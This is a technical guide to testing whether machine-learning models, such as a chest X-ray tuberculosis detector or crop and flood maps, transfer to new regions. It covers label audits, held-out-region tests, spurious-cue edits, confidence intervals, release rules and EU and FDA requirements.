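| Held-out-region test | Labels from two or more regions | Training data, ability to retrain | One training run per region, 1–3 days (est.) | Lost accuracy from any cause | Rules that hold in every tested region |
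| Labelled sample from the new region | 200 or more labelled cases | Outputs | Days to weeks of labelling (est.) | Lost accuracy in the place of use | Failures in small groups |
| Site probe | Cases from known regions | Internal activations | Half a day (est.) | Site information inside the model | Whether the output uses it |
| Reading a transparent model | The curves and the number of cases behind them | Whole model | 1–2 days with an expert for 50 terms (est.) | Implausible rules, even ones that transfer | Patterns spread over correlated features |
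| Black-box summary | Cases with named features | Outputs | Hours of computing, a day of review (est.) | Features with too much influence or the wrong direction | Cues that are not among the features |
| Search for unnamed cues | Many images, texts or recordings | Weights for most methods, outputs for some | BEE on ImageNet: 12 hours once, then 2 minutes per model; days of review (est.) | Cues nobody suspected | Cues that the clusters, captions or code can't express |
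| Changing a suspected cue | A few hundred cases and a realistic way to edit them | Outputs | One day per cue (est.) | Dependence of the output on the cue | Cues nobody suspects |
| Comparing unlabelled inputs | Inputs from both regions | Training inputs, sometimes outputs | Hours (est.) | Inputs unlike the training data | Familiar inputs with a different meaning |
| Blind trial with planted cues | Training data, uninformed reviewers | Ability to retrain | Ten training runs, 1–2 weeks (est.) | Reviews that miss obvious cues | Natural cues that are harder to find |

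BEE should need much less preparation for a two-class problem than for ImageNet. GPT-6 Astra typically took about 16 minutes to find a planted flaw in a clinical model, not including the time a person needs to check its reports. In most rows, people's time will cost more than computing.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and that help to plan the later ones.

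1. **Audit the labels.** Count the cases and the share of positives for each region, scanner, ward and year, and calculate the AUC that the region alone would give. In the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues used, this would have exposed the gap in disease rates before anyone trained a network. The result tells the team which regions to hold out and which groups to probe.
2. **Hold out regions.** This takes the most computing, but it measures the loss of accuracy directly and can run overnight.
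3. **Run a site probe.** The probe shows whether the model could be using any imbalance that the audit found.
4. **Review model-level effects with a domain expert.** The expert's time is usually the scarcest resource. By this stage the team can also show the expert the cases that went wrong in held-out regions.
5. **Change each suspected cue and measure the output.** Until then, a suspicion is only a reason to investigate.

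If time runs short, the site probe is the first step to drop, because a model can encode the site without using it in its predictions. The expert review should stay even if the model passes in every held-out region, since the asthma rule would have passed too. For a transparent model, reading the curves is quick enough to do right after the audit.

A search for unnamed cues takes days and produces many false leads, so it is hard to justify as the first check, even though the most dangerous cue may be one that nobody has thought of. It is a better use of time when accuracy has fallen in a held-out region and nobody can explain why, or when all the data come from one region and there is nothing to hold out.

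Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about how a model works can serve as evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the last step, a team can therefore write down each suspicion as a prediction that could fail, such as "adding the ward tag will switch at least 5% of negative predictions to positive". It should also make a control edit, such as adding a harmless mark of the same size, because any edit may change the model's predictions slightly. Repeating the test on a second training run shows whether the fault comes from the data and method or from one unlucky run.

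### When only outputs are available

A hospital that buys a model may only be able to submit X-rays and read the answers. It then can't use site probes, concept vectors, sparse autoencoders or heatmaps that use the network's internals. It also can't retrain the model with one region's data left out, or audit training data it has never seen.

The buyer can still label a local sample, summarise the influence of named features and edit suspected cues. The sample is a held-out-region test only if the developer had no data from that hospital, so the buyer has to ask. The buyer should also ask for the number of cases and share of positives at each training site, and for the model's score at each site when the developer left that site out of training. These figures don't reveal any patient's data, and they replace the first two steps of the order above.

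A check can detect much more with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers, because a cue can raise the predicted risk substantially without pushing it over the model's threshold.

### How many cases and regions

For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is 80% accurate on 200 test cases, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases, so 800 cases would give about plus or minus 2.8 points.

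Accuracy for the sick patients alone is much less certain. If 20 of the 200 patients are sick and the model finds 16 of them, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) is also 80%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The team can avoid this by choosing sick and healthy patients separately and reporting sensitivity alongside specificity (the share of healthy patients the model clears).

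The formula also assumes independent cases. Suppose 200 crop fields come from ten villages, with 20 fields in each, and errors within a village have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to about 9.4 points. The 200 fields provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

More cases per region do not make up for having few regions. Suppose a model scores 78%, 82% and 86% in three regions, each with so many cases that sampling error is negligible. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation is 4 points. If regional scores follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth region is

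82 ± 4.30 × 4 × √(1 + 1/3) = 82 ± 20 points

The factor of 4.30 is large because three scores give a poor estimate of how much regions vary. The fourth region could plausibly score anywhere from 62% to 100%, so a team that needs to know its score has to test there.

### Setting the release rule in advance

Writing the release rule before running the tests removes the temptation to look at the scores first and then find a reason why the worst region was unusual.

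Farajpoor and Narimani recommend working backwards from the decision the model will support. The team defines the action and the information available when someone must take it, then designs a test that reproduces the expected change in conditions. It also compares the model with a simpler one that uses the same inputs, and reports misses and false alarms separately. In their example, an accurate flood map made after the water has risen can guide inspections, but it isn't evidence that the model could have given a warning.

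The minimum score should apply to the lower end of the interval rather than to the measured score. The team then has to check that a good model has a fair chance of passing. Suppose the lower end must be at least 75%. With 200 cases, the model must get at least 161 right:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 200 cases |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 85% | 97% |

A model with a true accuracy of 80% meets the standard but would fail more than half the time. With 800 cases, it would pass about 93% of the time. If the team can't label that many cases, this rule will probably reject any model that is only slightly better than the minimum.

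The rule also needs to name the groups the team will score separately, the size of effect that makes a confirmed cue unacceptable, and the person who can stop the release, preferably someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

### After a failed check

Restricting where a model is used is the quickest remedy if it fails only in places or with equipment that the software can recognise. The software can reject X-rays from an untested scanner, or leave blank the parts of a map outside the model's area of applicability. This doesn't stop the model from relying on a misleading cue in inputs that resemble its training data.

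**Collecting data** suits a model that follows a sound rule but has seen too few cases like those in the new region. Even a few cases can help. In one example, 50 labelled Indian fields per crop were more useful than the whole American data set. If the model relies on a spurious cue, the most useful new cases are those where the cue points to the wrong answer.

**Retraining** can reduce reliance on a known cue. In deep feature reweighting, the team assembles a small dataset in which the cue is unrelated to the label, and trains only the model's last layer on it. Delzer and Bender describe this as fast and easy to implement. Group DRO trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group of cases it handles worst. Both methods require the team to know which training cases contain the cue, as did all but one of the five correction methods Delzer and Bender compared.

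Research has found that choosing between retrained versions of a model is unreliable when few validation cases contradict a spurious cue. If the cue matches the label in 98% of 200 validation images, only four images contradict it. With two of those in each class, accuracy on each pair can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A team may therefore have to collect more of these cases before it can tell whether retraining worked.

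Editing a model is practical mainly when the model is transparent. It requires running the whole set of tests afterwards, because even physically sensible edits made the earthquake model less accurate.

Not releasing the model is the right choice if the team can't get labels from the place where it will be used, or if the software can't recognise the cases the model gets wrong. It may also be the only choice when the label itself is wrong for the decision, as it was for pneumonia patients with asthma.

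### A worked release

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A team has trained a model to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using 24,000 images from country A, and wants to release it for screening at a hospital in country B. The team has ten working days, access to the weights and training data, and some of a radiologist's time. The hospital can provide 3,000 unlabelled X-rays now, and later 150 from patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 150 from patients without the disease.

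The team first writes its rule. In B, the lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 80% for sensitivity and 75% for specificity.

The label audit takes half a day. Three general hospitals supplied 21,000 images, 5% of which show tuberculosis. A specialist clinic supplied the other 3,000, 40% of which show it. The clinic uses only portable scanners, which print "PORTABLE" in a corner of the image, and the hospitals use only fixed ones. A model could therefore use that word to rank every clinic patient above every hospital patient, which would give an AUC of 0.73 without using any information from the lungs.

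The held-out tests take two days. The model's internal AUC is 0.92 overall but only about 0.87 within each site. When the team holds out each general hospital in turn, the AUC is 0.84 to 0.86, a small loss. When the team holds out the clinic, it is 0.80.

These results look acceptable, but they can't show whether the model reacts to the scanner marker. Each site in A uses one type of scanner, so a model that reacts to the marker raises the scores of all patients at a site or none. That doesn't change the patients' ranking or the AUC within the site. B's hospital uses both types, and 60% of its unlabelled X-rays have the marker because staff use portable scanners for routine screening.

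On day three, a site probe distinguishes healthy clinic patients from healthy hospital patients with 98% balanced accuracy. The radiologist then spends a day reviewing heatmaps grouped by similarity and identifies two suspected spurious cues, the marker and a black border around some of the clinic's images.

The team edits 500 X-rays of healthy hospital patients that the model correctly classified as healthy. Adding the marker changes the model's prediction to "tuberculosis" on 130 of them, a spurious score of 0.26. Adding the border changes 9, and a control edit, which adds a plain letter the same size as the marker, changes 8. The team drops the border from its list and confirms the marker as a spurious cue.

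It can now predict the damage in B. Suppose 970 of 1,000 people screened are healthy. If none of them had a marker, the model would wrongly flag 15%, or about 146 people. But 582 of the healthy people have a marker, and the model would clear about 495 of them without it. If the marker causes the model to flag 26% of those 495, that adds about 129 false alarms, and specificity falls from 85% to about 72%.

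Balancing the disease rates would mean discarding 1,105 of the 2,250 images with tuberculosis, so the team instead covers the corner of every image, in training and in use, and retrains the model. A new probe still recognises the clinic with 93% accuracy, because portable scans differ in more than the marker. The team can only find out whether the remaining differences affect the predictions by testing the model on the labelled X-rays from B.

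| Result in country B | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 90% (84–94%) | 88% (82–92%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 72% (64–79%) | 84% (77–89%) |
| Specificity, 60 fixed-scanner patients | 85% | 85% |
| Specificity, 90 portable-scanner patients | 63% | 83% |

The retrained model passes the rule that the original failed. The measured gap between scanners has almost disappeared, though with so few patients the true gap could still be as large as 14 points. At a disease rate of 3%, only about one flagged person in seven would have tuberculosis, so the hospital needs enough capacity for follow-up tests.

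All the labelled cases came from one hospital, so the team releases the model there and requires a local test before any other hospital in B can use it.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 10(4) (European Commission, *Article 10* page, July 2026 version), training and test data must take into account the geographical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Other parts of the article require developers to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people.

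Article 42 makes it easier to comply with Article 10(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system is presumed to comply if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. This standard differs from a held-out-region test, which neither article mentions. A developer who pools data from two countries and splits them at random could qualify for the presumption, although such a split can hide a spurious cue. Training in one country and testing successfully in another might not be enough to qualify.

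These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An ordinary crop map would probably fall into neither category. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

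How the act applies to medical devices could still change. The law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, reports that EU legislators rejected a proposal in May 2026 to exempt these devices from most of the act. But the new regulation lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those of Article 10, where device law already gives equivalent protection. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), reports that a pending revision of the device rules would make them the primary framework.

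Once the regulation's duties apply, a company that builds a high-risk system on another firm's model will also need a written agreement specifying the information and technical access it will get. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt. A developer who can see only the outputs of a supplier's model could use this agreement to ask for results broken down by training site.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after release (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells writes that under the guidance developers should validate performance across representative populations and address bias early. The FDA had put the final version on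 its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to a model when it first applies for authorisation, then make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer that expects to retrain with data from new hospitals could include the retraining and the tests in this plan.

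TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for papers on clinical prediction models and does not set a minimum standard of performance. According to *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, a related guideline for diagnostic studies, require researchers to describe clearly where the data came from, how they validated the model and the conditions under which its accuracy applies. *TRIAGE* itself recommends independent cohorts, preferably from several institutions, with results for each site as well as the average.

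### How often developers test at outside sites

Even for authorised medical devices, public records don't always show whether a clinical performance study was done. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's information on 903 devices. That information reported a study for 55.9% of them, stated that there was none for 24.1%, and didn't specify for the rest.

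Information about test sites is scarcer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found site locations for only 127 of 691 devices, with a median of four sites. Among devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. At 80% accuracy, 300 independent cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4.5 points for the whole sample, and a much wider one for each site.

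Testing at several sites seems to have become more common. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to read the summaries of 1,227 devices authorised between 1995 and 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective tests, which follow new patients, stayed near 10%.

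The exact levels are uncertain. In a comparison with human readings of 130 summaries, GPT-4.1 recognised 90% of the multi-site tests but wrongly reported one for 15% of the devices without one. Correcting for those error rates would lower a measured 20% to about 7%, and a measured 50% to about 47%. Multi-site tests also may not include outside sites, because the same hospitals may have supplied training data.

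In published research, the share of models tested on outside data varies widely by field:

- *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found external validation in 75.8% of 91 studies.
- *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found it in a third of studies of intensive care patients. Where a comparison was possible, the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data.
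- *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* found it for 21.6% of models, and only 12.4% had a test in a different place. None of the externally validated models used machine learning methods beyond conventional regression.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* acknowledges that the true share of validated models may be higher than it reports, because it included only tests on existing records and left out prospective studies and clinical trials.

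*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the FDA's authorised devices to registered prospective trials. It warns that FDA clearance often opens the way to worldwide use, including in poorer countries where nobody has validated the device locally.

For maps of floods, fires and other hazards, the evidence comes from research papers rather than released products. Of the 137 studies that Farajpoor and Narimani reviewed, 98 included a test on data that differed from the training data, but these tests were often secondary to the main result. For the main result, 31 studies held out an event, such as a particular flood, slightly fewer held out a region, and only two held out a type of sensor. A team that plans to use a map model with a new satellite will therefore find few published tests to rely on.
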